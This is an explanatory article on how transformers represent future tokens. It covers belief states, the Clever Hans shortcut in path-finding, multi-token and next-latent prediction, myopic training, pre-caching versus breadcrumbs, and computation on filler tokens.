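Hu and colleagues proved that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in its final vector, from which it computes its output. The example with three hidden states shows why, since the final vector can be the same after every history that leaves the next bit random. The theorem does not establish what lower layers represent.

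*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that because attention can look up past tokens, nothing pushes a transformer to compress the past into a compact state. The paper tests this on random taxi routes through Manhattan, given as sequences of turns. A standard transformer's top prediction for the next turn was always legal. But when two different routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model continued them identically only 65 percent of the time. Repeatedly forcing it to take random detours also reduced its share of valid routes from 97 to 85 percent.

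A model with a correct map would score 100 percent on all these tests. The Manhattan model is consistent with the argument about optimal predictors, because choosing a legal turn is much easier than getting every probability right. But it shows that near-perfect next-token accuracy is poor evidence for a coherent belief state.

So a transformer may represent more than the next token requires even when nothing forces it to. In the grid-walker models, keeping the extra information was easier than removing it. In other cases, a model may save work by computing something once and reusing it later.

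### When training misses what prediction needs

A model can also fail to represent information that it needs for the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show this with a path-finding task. Several separate arms lead out from a starting point, and the model has to write the path to the end of one of them. Suppose the arms are 5→8→2 and 5→3→9 and the goal is 9. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the correct answer is 5, 3, 9. To choose 3 rather than 8, the model has to know which arm ends in 9. This is easy to find by working backwards, since only 3 leads to 9 and only 5 leads to 3.

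Training makes this harder because the model always receives the correct preceding tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. Given the 3, it can predict the 9 by finding the link that starts with 3, without considering the goal. The same shortcut works for every token after the first step, however long the arms are. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

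After the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from predicting the first step. But a model that gets even one backward step wrong will usually predict the first step no better than by guessing, so partial progress doesn't improve its predictions. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model has to find the one correct combination out of 100,000. Hu and colleagues proved that, once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously hard for gradient-based training.

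Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 examples. All fitted the training data, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which is right 50 percent of the time with two arms and 20 percent with five. Given a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that learned to write the path in reverse did far better, so these architectures are capable of the task.

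*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found the same failure with five arms, where a standard model's accuracy stayed at one in five. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in a flexible order, solved the task almost perfectly.

The chain rule guarantees that an accurate next-token predictor exists for this task. Such a predictor would have to represent where each arm ends, but training did not produce one. We can therefore infer little about a particular model from what an optimal predictor must represent, unless we have evidence that the model predicts nearly optimally.

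It is less clear how far the result extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories pose a similar problem when the conflict comes before its backstory, because a writer has to plan the backstory first. A model that can write out intermediate steps can avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards in writing before it answers.

The shortcut may not be the whole explanation either. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the arms with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every step and the shortcut never works. Ordinary next-token training then improved with more data and larger models instead of staying at chance. In most settings it still did worse than training on several tokens at once, so it has some disadvantage besides the shortcut.

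Next-token training can even succeed on a version of the original task. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had models memorise one huge graph in their weights instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The models learned every link separately, in both directions, and practised full paths to some of the endpoints. They could then write paths to endpoints whose full paths they had never practised. The vectors they had learned for the points reflected distances across the whole graph, even between points that never appeared together in training. This map of the graph let the models find a path without chaining many separate links. Neither the training objective nor a lack of space for a plain list of links explains why the models learned such a map.

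### Training on more of the future

Several methods change the training objective so that a model has to represent more of the future. Multi-token prediction adds extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same internal state. For *k* tokens, the loss at position *t* is

−(1/k) [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

The model has to predict the second token without being given the first, so the shortcut becomes less useful. After training, the model can still write one token at a time without the extra outputs.

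Huang and colleagues found that predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent on graphs with two arms, each a path of five points. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the first layer learned to attend to the goal and the second to find the point leading to it. They attribute this to the extra output, which gives the first layer its own training signal. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with ordinary training to 87.5 percent with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent.

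In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a version of multi-token prediction that predicts the whole path at once solved graphs with two short arms but failed on graphs with five arms or arms of 20 points. They also proved that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state. Suppose that after one prompt the next two tokens are 00 or 11 with equal probability, and after another they are two independent random bits. After either prompt, each token on its own has a 50 percent chance of being 0. A model that predicts the tokens separately could therefore represent the two prompts identically, although their futures differ.

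Hu and colleagues' method, the Belief State Transformer, adds a second network that reads the end of the text backwards. Given the beginning and the end, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does this perfectly, the state computed from the beginning is a belief state, because it contains enough information to sample the last token of the text, then the one before it given the last, and so on back to the current position. The model solved all the graphs they tried, and its accuracy fell to chance when they removed either the backward network or the prediction of the preceding token.

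In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a summary of the future instead of particular tokens. The simplest summary is an unordered list of the tokens that will appear. This gave perfect accuracy on graphs with two arms of length six and eight, where next-token training and training on one extra token both failed. Much of natural text is unpredictable, so they also tried a learned summary, using the internal state of a separate language model trained from right to left as the target.

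With the learned summary, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 76.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.8 percent for ordinary training. On GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, it scored slightly lower, at 70.5 percent against 71.6. At 3 billion parameters, the variant of multi-token prediction used in DeepSeek-V3 did better than the learned summary on most tasks. Training the backward model roughly doubles the computation, and using that extra computation in another way might produce some of the same gain.

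Teoh and colleagues' method, next-latent prediction, trains a small auxiliary network to predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current state and the next token. If both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the current state must be a belief state, which is enough to generate the rest of the text without consulting the past. One can sample a token from the state, compute the next state from the two, and repeat. Training therefore pushes the transformer to compress the past into its current state, as a recurrent network must by design, without changing the transformer's architecture.

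On path-finding, the method solved nearly every graph at all three sizes tested, the largest of which had seven arms. The Belief State Transformer failed on the seven-arm graphs, though this setting was harder than the one Hu and colleagues had tested it in. On the Manhattan routes, the share of identical continuations rose from 65 to 71 percent, and the share of valid routes under random detours rose from 85 to 95 percent. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 33.1 to 54.8 percent when the auxiliary network looked one step ahead, and to 58.7 percent when it looked eight steps ahead.

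The benefit for ordinary language was much smaller. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2 percent on a set of standard benchmarks when trained with next-latent prediction two steps ahead, and 58.8 percent with ordinary training. Next-latent prediction also made them slightly worse at predicting the next token. On short children's stories, linear probes on the final-layer states predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead best when the model had been trained with next-latent prediction. Probing the final layer puts ordinary models at a disadvantage, because information about later tokens is not useful there. They may represent more about later parts of the story in earlier layers.

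## Preparing for later tokens versus reusing present work

A transformer often stores information at one position and uses it at a later one. Wu and colleagues describe two ways training could lead to this. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes a feature because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to be the best for later predictions, so later positions reuse them.

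In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model has to represent the word "capital" to predict "of". If it reuses that representation at "is" to work out the city, this is an example of breadcrumbs. The model is pre-caching if it retrieves Austin earlier, at "Texas", and learned to do so because this improved the later prediction.

One reason to expect pre-caching is that training minimizes the loss summed over all positions, so early computation that improves later predictions lowers the loss. Another is that a transformer has the same number of layers at every position, so where the next token is obvious, it could use its spare capacity to prepare for harder predictions to come. If models pre-cache a lot, they should predict much worse when trained so that later losses cannot influence earlier positions.

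The case for breadcrumbs is that successive predictions mostly depend on the same things. The topic of a text and the grammar of a sentence matter for the next word and for the ten words after it. The residual stream has limited room, so a feature that doesn't help predict the next token may displace one that would. If this is right, removing the influence of later losses should do little harm, because the model would compute nearly the same features without them.

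### Blocking the signal from later losses

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it helps to write θᵢ for the copy used at position *i*. The loss at position *j* depends on θ₁ to θⱼ, because attention at *j* reads states that the model computed with all of them. The gradient of the total loss is therefore a sum with one line for each position:

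∇L = (∇₁ℓ₁ + ∇₁ℓ₂ + … + ∇₁ℓₙ)
  + (∇₂ℓ₂ + … + ∇₂ℓₙ)
  + … + ∇ₙℓₙ

Here ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the gradient of the loss at *j* with respect to θᵢ. The terms with *i* = *j* improve the present prediction. The other terms carry the gradient of a later loss back through attention to an earlier computation, and can train a model to pre-cache.

With 64 predictions, there are 64 immediate terms and 2,016 from later losses, but the immediate terms are much stronger on average. Wu and colleagues measured both groups during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model. The combined immediate terms always had a larger norm (overall size) than the combined later terms.

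Myopic training leaves out the gradient terms from later losses. The model still uses earlier states when it makes a prediction, but training treats those states as fixed numbers. A wrong prediction at "is" can teach the model to read the state at "Texas" differently, but it can't teach the model to compute Austin there. The later loss still updates the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values, because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the later position's computation.

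One measure, the myopia gap, is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. To estimate it, researchers train one model myopically and another normally, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. The result is only an estimate, partly because the proof that myopic training produces a truly myopic model assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have.

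The local myopia bonus is about one particular trained model, with weights θ*. It measures how much better the model could predict the next token if it kept all its earlier states and used different weights only at the position that makes the prediction:

bonus(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

The last entry in each pair of round brackets is the set of weights used at position *i* itself. To estimate the bonus, Wu and colleagues freeze the ordinary model and train a second one that takes all earlier states from it. No later position uses the second model's states, so all its computation can go toward predicting the next token. A large bonus would mean the ordinary model trades accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones.

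### A task that rewards early computation

In Wu and colleagues' number task, the model also receives a switch *zₙ* at each position, which tells it whether to output the sum of sines or just the current number *xₙ*. The switch is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the correct output is

yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ

A two-layer transformer can solve this easily if it computes values that later positions will need. In the first layer, each position computes the sine of its own number. In the second, attention can directly add up the ten previous sines because its output is a weighted sum. The feedforward network then only has to choose between this sum and the current number.

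If the model doesn't work ahead, its second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once. This is much harder because the feedforward network has to approximate a function of ten variables instead of one. The function also oscillates quickly, with about six full waves as *x* goes from −2 to 2.

Wu and colleagues trained models with ordinary and myopic training and divided the loss by *p*, because the sum is required at only that fraction of positions. At *p* = 0.3, the loss was 0.0030 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one. Always answering zero when the sum is required would give 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little about the sum. Even at *p* = 0.01, where most sines are never used, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10, respectively. Probes on the ordinary model gave results consistent with the two-step solution, recovering only the current number's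 sine after the first layer, but earlier numbers' sines as well after the second.

This shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, but the task strongly favours it, because a myopic model has nothing useful to reuse from earlier positions except the raw numbers.

Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the myopic model. Both were almost perfect when neither number had more than three digits.

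How far ahead models prepare also seems to depend on the data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's states into short codes and measures how much information the codes contain about tokens at different distances. This information declined steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar, but remained high for later tokens on a path-finding task, including in models trained only on next-token prediction. The measure can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, since either would put information about later tokens into the states.

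### The gap in ordinary language

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages. They also trained a version that could not read earlier positions.

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (earlier states from the frozen ordinary model) | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

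The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 percent less probability on average (using the geometric mean). Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. The myopic model therefore got 94 percent as much benefit from context as the ordinary model, using states it computed only for the present prediction. This is good evidence for breadcrumbs in a small model.

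There was also some pre-caching. On passages from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one on the first few tokens and worse on later ones, as one would expect if ordinary training leads a model to use some of its early computation to prepare for later tokens.

A small gap shows that a model can do almost as well without pre-caching, but an ordinarily trained model may still pre-cache. For example, if pre-caching made present predictions worse by 0.50 and later ones better by 0.52 (invented numbers), the gap would be only 0.02, even though the model devoted a lot of capacity to pre-caching.

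The local myopia bonus helps to rule this out for GPT-2. It was also 0.02 (3.28 minus 3.26), so the ordinary model lost little present accuracy, although a better-trained second model might have found a larger bonus. But the bonus measures only the present accuracy lost to pre-caching, and a model could pre-cache a lot at easy positions, where it has spare capacity, while losing almost none.

Rofin and colleagues found more evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2 2B. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they compared how much deleting it affected the immediate prediction and later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict, from a single state, tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions. Rofin and colleagues conclude that models can anticipate later tokens because predictions at different positions need similar features,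 not because the models plan implicitly.

That conclusion may be too strong. A linear map finds features that predict a particular later word, but a feature can be important later without predicting any particular word. For example, a feature that tracks how many brackets are open in a piece of code does little to predict the word five tokens later, but the model needs it to close the brackets correctly.

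### Does pre-caching grow with scale?

Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible in the largest models.

These runs are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because they started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training. Each model then trained on 10 million passages of 64 tokens, too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. A model that already relies on pre-caching has to reorganise when myopic training begins. If larger models have more to reorganise, the gap would grow with size even if they could eventually do just as well without pre-caching. Starting from checkpoints could also make the measured gap too small, because a myopic model may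 keep useful features from ordinary training.

The short passages probably reduce the gap too, because each computation can help with only a few dozen later predictions, rather than the thousands in a long document. Longer texts could increase the gap at every model size, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would change how the gap varies with size. A growing gap in these models is therefore a reason to suspect that pre-caching increases with scale, but it doesn't show by how much.

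In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later tokens compete for the same states. They trained models from scratch on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Their model processes each token in two steps. The first produces a state that all later positions can read, and the second produces the prediction. Later positions can read the second step's state only while it is among the 64 most recent.

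This design reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes, and its advantage grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion, but it uses nearly twice as much computation per token. A control model had the same extra step but used one set of states for both jobs. The design's loss was lower than the control's by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. So separating the two jobs helped by about the same amount at each size, and almost all of the growth in the advantage over the standard transformer came from the extra step.

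If the features needed now and later were always the same, separating the two jobs should not help. It helps slightly, so the strictest version of the breadcrumbs hypothesis is probably wrong. Like the local myopia bonus, this experiment measures how much the jobs compete, which may be much less than how much a model pre-caches.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, lowered a transformer's loss without extra computation by dividing it into two stacks of layers with separate weights, one to store context and one to make predictions. At 92 million parameters (excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors), the loss was 2.865 for a standard transformer and 2.838 for the divided model. It fell to 2.801 when every prediction layer could read the storage stack's final output, so some of the total improvement comes from a better connection between the stacks, not from separating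 them.

A probe predicted the next token much better from the prediction stack than from the top layer of the storage stack, where it did about as badly as a predictor that sees only the current token. The storage stack had instead learned to represent the token before each position.

This record helps the model copy from earlier in a text. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, followed later by "Ada" alone. At "Lovelace", the storage stack records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the prediction stack uses that record to find "Lovelace". Kim disabled the three attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the record. The loss on tokens that the model could have copied this way rose by between 0.095 and 0.202, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 when Kim disabled other heads.

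The storage stack is close to being a part of the model that serves only later tokens, but the prediction at each position also uses the state stored there. Knowing the previous token helps with the present prediction too, so some of the stored information could still be a breadcrumb, meaning information computed for the present prediction that is also useful for later ones.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are an extreme test of whether models work ahead. They are tokens with no relevant content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between a question and its answer. After "1 2 3 4", the next token is almost certainly 5, and predicting it requires no information about the question. Any work the model does on the question at these positions can only help it predict later tokens.

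Wu and colleagues tested this with multiplication. They wrote numbers with the last digit first and padded them with zeros, so that 73 became 37000 at a length of five. They trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros are easy to predict, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The ordinary model became more accurate with the longer padding and multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39 to 5 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did not learn to compute on the zeros and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find. This is direct evidence for pre-caching, because the two models differed only in whether later losses could shape earlier computations.

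Large language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, but many later ones do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. Counting to 300 before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition problems. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to gain measurably from filler or from repeating the problem. On generated arithmetic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2 percent with neither, 31.8 percent with filler, and 68.3 percent with the problem repeated ten times.

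Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda's *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, and found results just as uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either task. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98 percent on both, so it had almost no room to improve.

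Small open models also benefit. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), they gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, and the smaller ones tended to gain more.

Better answers with filler do not prove that a model works on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions from receiving information from any earlier text, including the question. Filler still improved Qwen3-235B's answers to multiplication problems presented without worked examples. Since the model could not have worked on the problem at those positions, the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

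*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides much stronger evidence by examining the states at the filler positions. On systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent in DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent in Kimi K2, both large open models. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the paper's tasks, as expected if the models use filler to work on the question.

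One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to states from intermediate layers, which shows the tokens that score highest for each state. On questions of this kind, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, often both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

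An intervention showed that the model uses these states. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death. They replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question with those from the other. Among the model's possible next tokens, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 on average, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The states at the dots therefore contain information about the question that affects the answer, though the model doesn't rely on them alone.

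The breadcrumbs hypothesis can't easily explain why a model would represent an atomic number in a row of dots, because the number doesn't help predict another dot. But this doesn't prove that later losses trained the model to compute it there. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights trained to retrieve atomic numbers where they are immediately useful may also retrieve them at a dot where the question is available in context. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Myopic training, which blocks the signal from later losses, doesn't prevent circuit sharing, so even a model trained this way could compute features that its next prediction doesn't need.

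## How training creates features the next token does not need

Rofin and colleagues developed a way to distinguish pre-caching from circuit sharing by tracing how training shaped one feature at one position. The full method requires training a model twice, so they used it on small transformers and applied a rougher version to Gemma 2 2B, which was already trained.

### Three parts of the gradient

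The method starts from a single state, the residual stream at position *i* after layer *k*. The gradient connects each loss to the weights along many paths through the network, and every path either passes through this state or avoids it. To separate the two groups, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient operation. It leaves the model's predictions unchanged but treats the chosen state as a constant when calculating the gradient, which cuts every path through it. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j* and ℓⱼˢᵍ is the same loss with the state held constant, the three parts are

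direct = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓᵢˢᵍ

pre-cached = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓⱼˢᵍ)

shared = Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼˢᵍ

The direct part is the gradient from the immediate next prediction that flows through the chosen state. The pre-cached part is the gradient from later predictions that flows through the same state, which attention at later positions can read. Earlier predictions don't depend on the state, so their terms are zero. The shared part is the gradient that bypasses the state. The three parts sum exactly to the full gradient ∇L because the stop-gradient terms cancel.

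In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the gradient for one weight might be −0.1 from the loss on "is" and −0.8 from the loss on "Austin" (all numbers here are invented). If these become −0.1 and −0.5 when the state at "Texas" is held constant, the direct part is 0, the pre-cached part is −0.3 and the shared part is −0.6, which add up to the full −0.9. Most of the gradient comes from the weight's use at other positions, such as "is", where retrieving Austin helps predict the next token.

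Whether a training signal is pre-cached or direct depends on which state you consider. Suppose the loss on "Austin" trains the model to compute something at "Texas" that attention then brings to "is". That signal is pre-cached for the state at "Texas" and direct for the state at "is".

The direct part trains features that improve the next prediction. It can briefly reinforce an unneeded feature while the model still predicts badly, but an optimal prediction doesn't depend on that feature. The pre-cached part can train intermediate results that are useless until a later position reads them. This lets a transformer learn procedures that take two or more attention layers, where an earlier layer computes a result that a later one uses.

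The shared part can spread a feature to positions where it isn't useful, but only if computing it at some other position reduces the loss. The benefit there may come from pre-caching, so a large shared part doesn't show that the feature helped predict the next token at any position.

### Tracing a feature through training

The gradient concerns all the weights at once, so Rofin and colleagues need a way to connect it to one feature. They compare the feature's strength partway through training, *s*, with its strength in the finished model on the same text, *s\**, and define the mismatch as

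R = ½ (s − s*)²

The influence of any part G of the gradient is its dot product with the gradient of the mismatch, ⟨∇R, G⟩. This influence is positive if a training step using only G would bring the feature closer to its final strength.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.2 and will end at 1.0, so the mismatch is 0.32. If the direct part of a training step raises the strength by 0.05, the mismatch falls by about 0.04. If the shared part of the same step lowers the strength by 0.01, the mismatch rises by about 0.008, and the shared influence is negative. Summed over the whole of training, the three influences approximately account for the difference between the untrained and the finished model:

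R at the start ≈ η × (total direct + total pre-cached + total shared influence)

Here η is the size of the training steps, and the approximation is good only if the steps are small.

The calculation requires the finished model, because *s\** and the feature's direction both come from it. Rofin and colleagues first train a model normally and fit linear probes to find the feature directions. They then train it again from the same starting weights, with the same random seed and data order, so that the second run repeats the first. During the second run, they compute the influences for every batch and add them up. Saving every part of the gradient during the first run would make the second unnecessary, but it would take an enormous amount of disk space.

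They also had to adapt the method to Adam, the standard training procedure, which bases each step on running averages of past gradients. They kept a separate running average for each of the three parts but scaled all of them by the same factors, so the parts still add up to Adam's step.

Influence describes the course that training took, but it can't show that a feature would be missing without one part of the gradient, since the other parts might have produced it anyway. Testing that requires removing a part and training again. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use *m*-untied training, in which the model has one set of weights for positions up to a chosen point *m* and another for positions after it. Weights learned after *m* therefore no longer run before it. Later positions still attend to the keys and values that the first set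 computed, so later losses can still train the earlier computation through attention.

The method blocks weight sharing only between positions on opposite sides of *m*. In a model that is both untied and myopic, nothing after *m* can affect the weights used before it.

### Two tasks that begin with random letters

Rofin and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial tasks. In both, each sequence has 20 tokens, each token is one of three letters, and the first ten are random. In the Majority task, the other ten repeat the most frequent letter from the first half, or are drawn from the tied letters if there is a tie. For example, B A C B B A C A B C is followed by ten Bs, because B appears four times and A and C appear three times each.

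The feature of interest is the most frequent letter so far. During the first half, every letter has a one-in-three chance of coming next, whatever came before, so an optimal predictor can ignore this feature. It first needs the feature at the tenth letter, because the next token depends on it.

A single attention head can solve the task by giving all positions equal weight, which amounts to counting the letters. At the tenth position, the head can count all ten letters without using a running count from earlier positions. But in an ordinary transformer the same head also runs at the fourth and seventh letters, where it produces a running count that isn't needed.

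The measurements fit this account. In models that solved Majority, the influence on the feature was mostly shared during the first half, and this changed at the tenth letter. Probes read the feature from the first half least reliably when Rofin and colleagues blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and more reliably when they allowed either one.

The second task, Conditioned Majority, depends on the letters that follow an A. If the random first half is A B C A B A C B A B, the letter after A is B three times and C once, so the second half is all B. A transformer can solve this with two layers. The first layer stores, at each position, whether the previous letter is A. The second layer uses this feature to count only the letters that follow an A. The feature "the previous letter is A" again does not help predict the next letter during the random half.

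The table gives the share of sequences for which two-layer models correctly predicted the first letter of the second half, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied at the tenth letter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic models fail on the second task because the record made at one letter is useful mainly to later positions that read it. Myopic training blocks the signal from those positions, so the first layer doesn't learn to make the record. Circuit sharing can't solve this, because the record is immediately useful at hardly any position from which it could spread. Without the record, the second layer can't determine which letters followed an A. The myopic models' 76 percent is still well above one in three. Part of this may come from counting all the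 letters, since a letter that often follows A also tends to be frequent overall.

Untying the weights did no harm on Conditioned Majority, and probes read the record better from the untied models than from the ordinary ones. In the untied models, pre-caching clearly produced the feature during the first half, while the ordinary models showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suggest that signals shared from the second half led the ordinary models to learn a less robust shortcut. If so, circuit sharing can also interfere with a feature that later positions need.

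Features that are not needed to predict the next token can have quite different roles. The record in Conditioned Majority is an intermediate result, and the model fails without it. The running count in Majority is largely a by-product. A probe can find it, but the model can solve the task without using it.

### Children's stories

For natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by a language model. Each training passage was a 64-token excerpt from a random place in a story. The average loss over ten training runs was 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones, which means the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability (by geometric mean).

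They then looked at which features depended on pre-caching. Twenty of the features were grammatical: the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations between words. Another was the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, which a model can infer only from the excerpt's content.

Probes read nearly all of these features about equally well from ordinary and myopic models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on the grammatical features was larger than the pre-cached influence in every layer, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require pre-caching. But the current word's part of speech is very useful for predicting the next word, so this result concerns features that next-token prediction needs and gives little evidence about where surplus features come from.

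For the position in the story, pre-cached influence was larger than direct influence in the second and third layers, smaller in the first, and slightly smaller in the fourth. Pre-cached influence started to matter only partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit involving the feature developed then.

It makes sense that later losses help train this feature, because the position in the story changes so slowly that an estimate made at one token is still good twenty tokens later. The estimate may also help predict the immediate next token, since stories begin and end in typical ways. A feature can therefore develop largely through pre-caching and still be needed at the position where the model computes it.

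Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their evidence is a loss gap of 0.76 per token, compared with 0.12 in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. Both experiments used 64-token passages, so passage length can't explain the roughly sixfold difference.

One likely reason is that the two papers describe different ways of blocking the gradient. Wu and colleagues block it at the earlier state, so a later loss can still train the weights that turn this state into a key and a value. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the model has computed the keys and values, so those weights can learn only from each position's attention to itself. If the state at "Texas" contains a feature that would help at "is", the first method lets training adjust the key at "Texas" to make the feature easier to retrieve from "is". The second lets training adjust only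 the query at "is". The 0.76 may therefore come partly from making breadcrumbs harder to read, as well as from removing pre-cached features.

The small models also trained only briefly. They took 1,000 steps of 1,024 passages each, going through 256,000 passages four times, while GPT-2 trained on 4.6 million different ones. A model in *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) with a residual stream half as wide but three times as many layers reached a loss of 2.02, well below the 2.53 of Rofin and colleagues' ordinary models. The comparison is loose because the two papers prepared their data differently, but it suggests that the ordinary models could have improved further. Some of the gap between the ordinary and myopic models might then reflect slower learning under myopic training, and more steps might have narrowed it.

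The models also differ greatly in size, but it's unclear in which direction this affects the results. A small model has less capacity to recompute what it can't store in advance, but in Wu and colleagues' Pythia experiments the gap grew with size. Training the same model on the same stories with both ways of blocking the gradient would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Until someone does this, 0.76 is not a good estimate of how much language models rely on pre-caching.

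### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model would be far too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated the balance of direct and pre-cached influence from the finished model. They deleted a feature at one token and measured how much each of the following predictions changed. Their measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If *d*₁ is the change in the prediction of the immediate next token, *d*₂ the change for the token after that, and so on, the ratio of later to immediate effect is

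Q(w) = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later ones by a total of 0.10 has a Q of 5.

Both the direct and the pre-cached part of the gradient pass through the state that contains the feature, so each part's influence is roughly proportional to how much its losses rise when the feature is missing. If the model's probabilities are correct, this rise equals the divergence, and Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. The estimate holds only near the end of training. A feature that developed because of later losses could have a low Q if the model then began to use it to predict the next token.

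Q also does not measure circuit sharing. The shared part of the gradient flows through paths that avoid the state, so changing the state cannot measure it. A high Q shows that later predictions depend on a feature much more than the next-token prediction does, but the model may have learned to compute that feature because it was useful at other positions.

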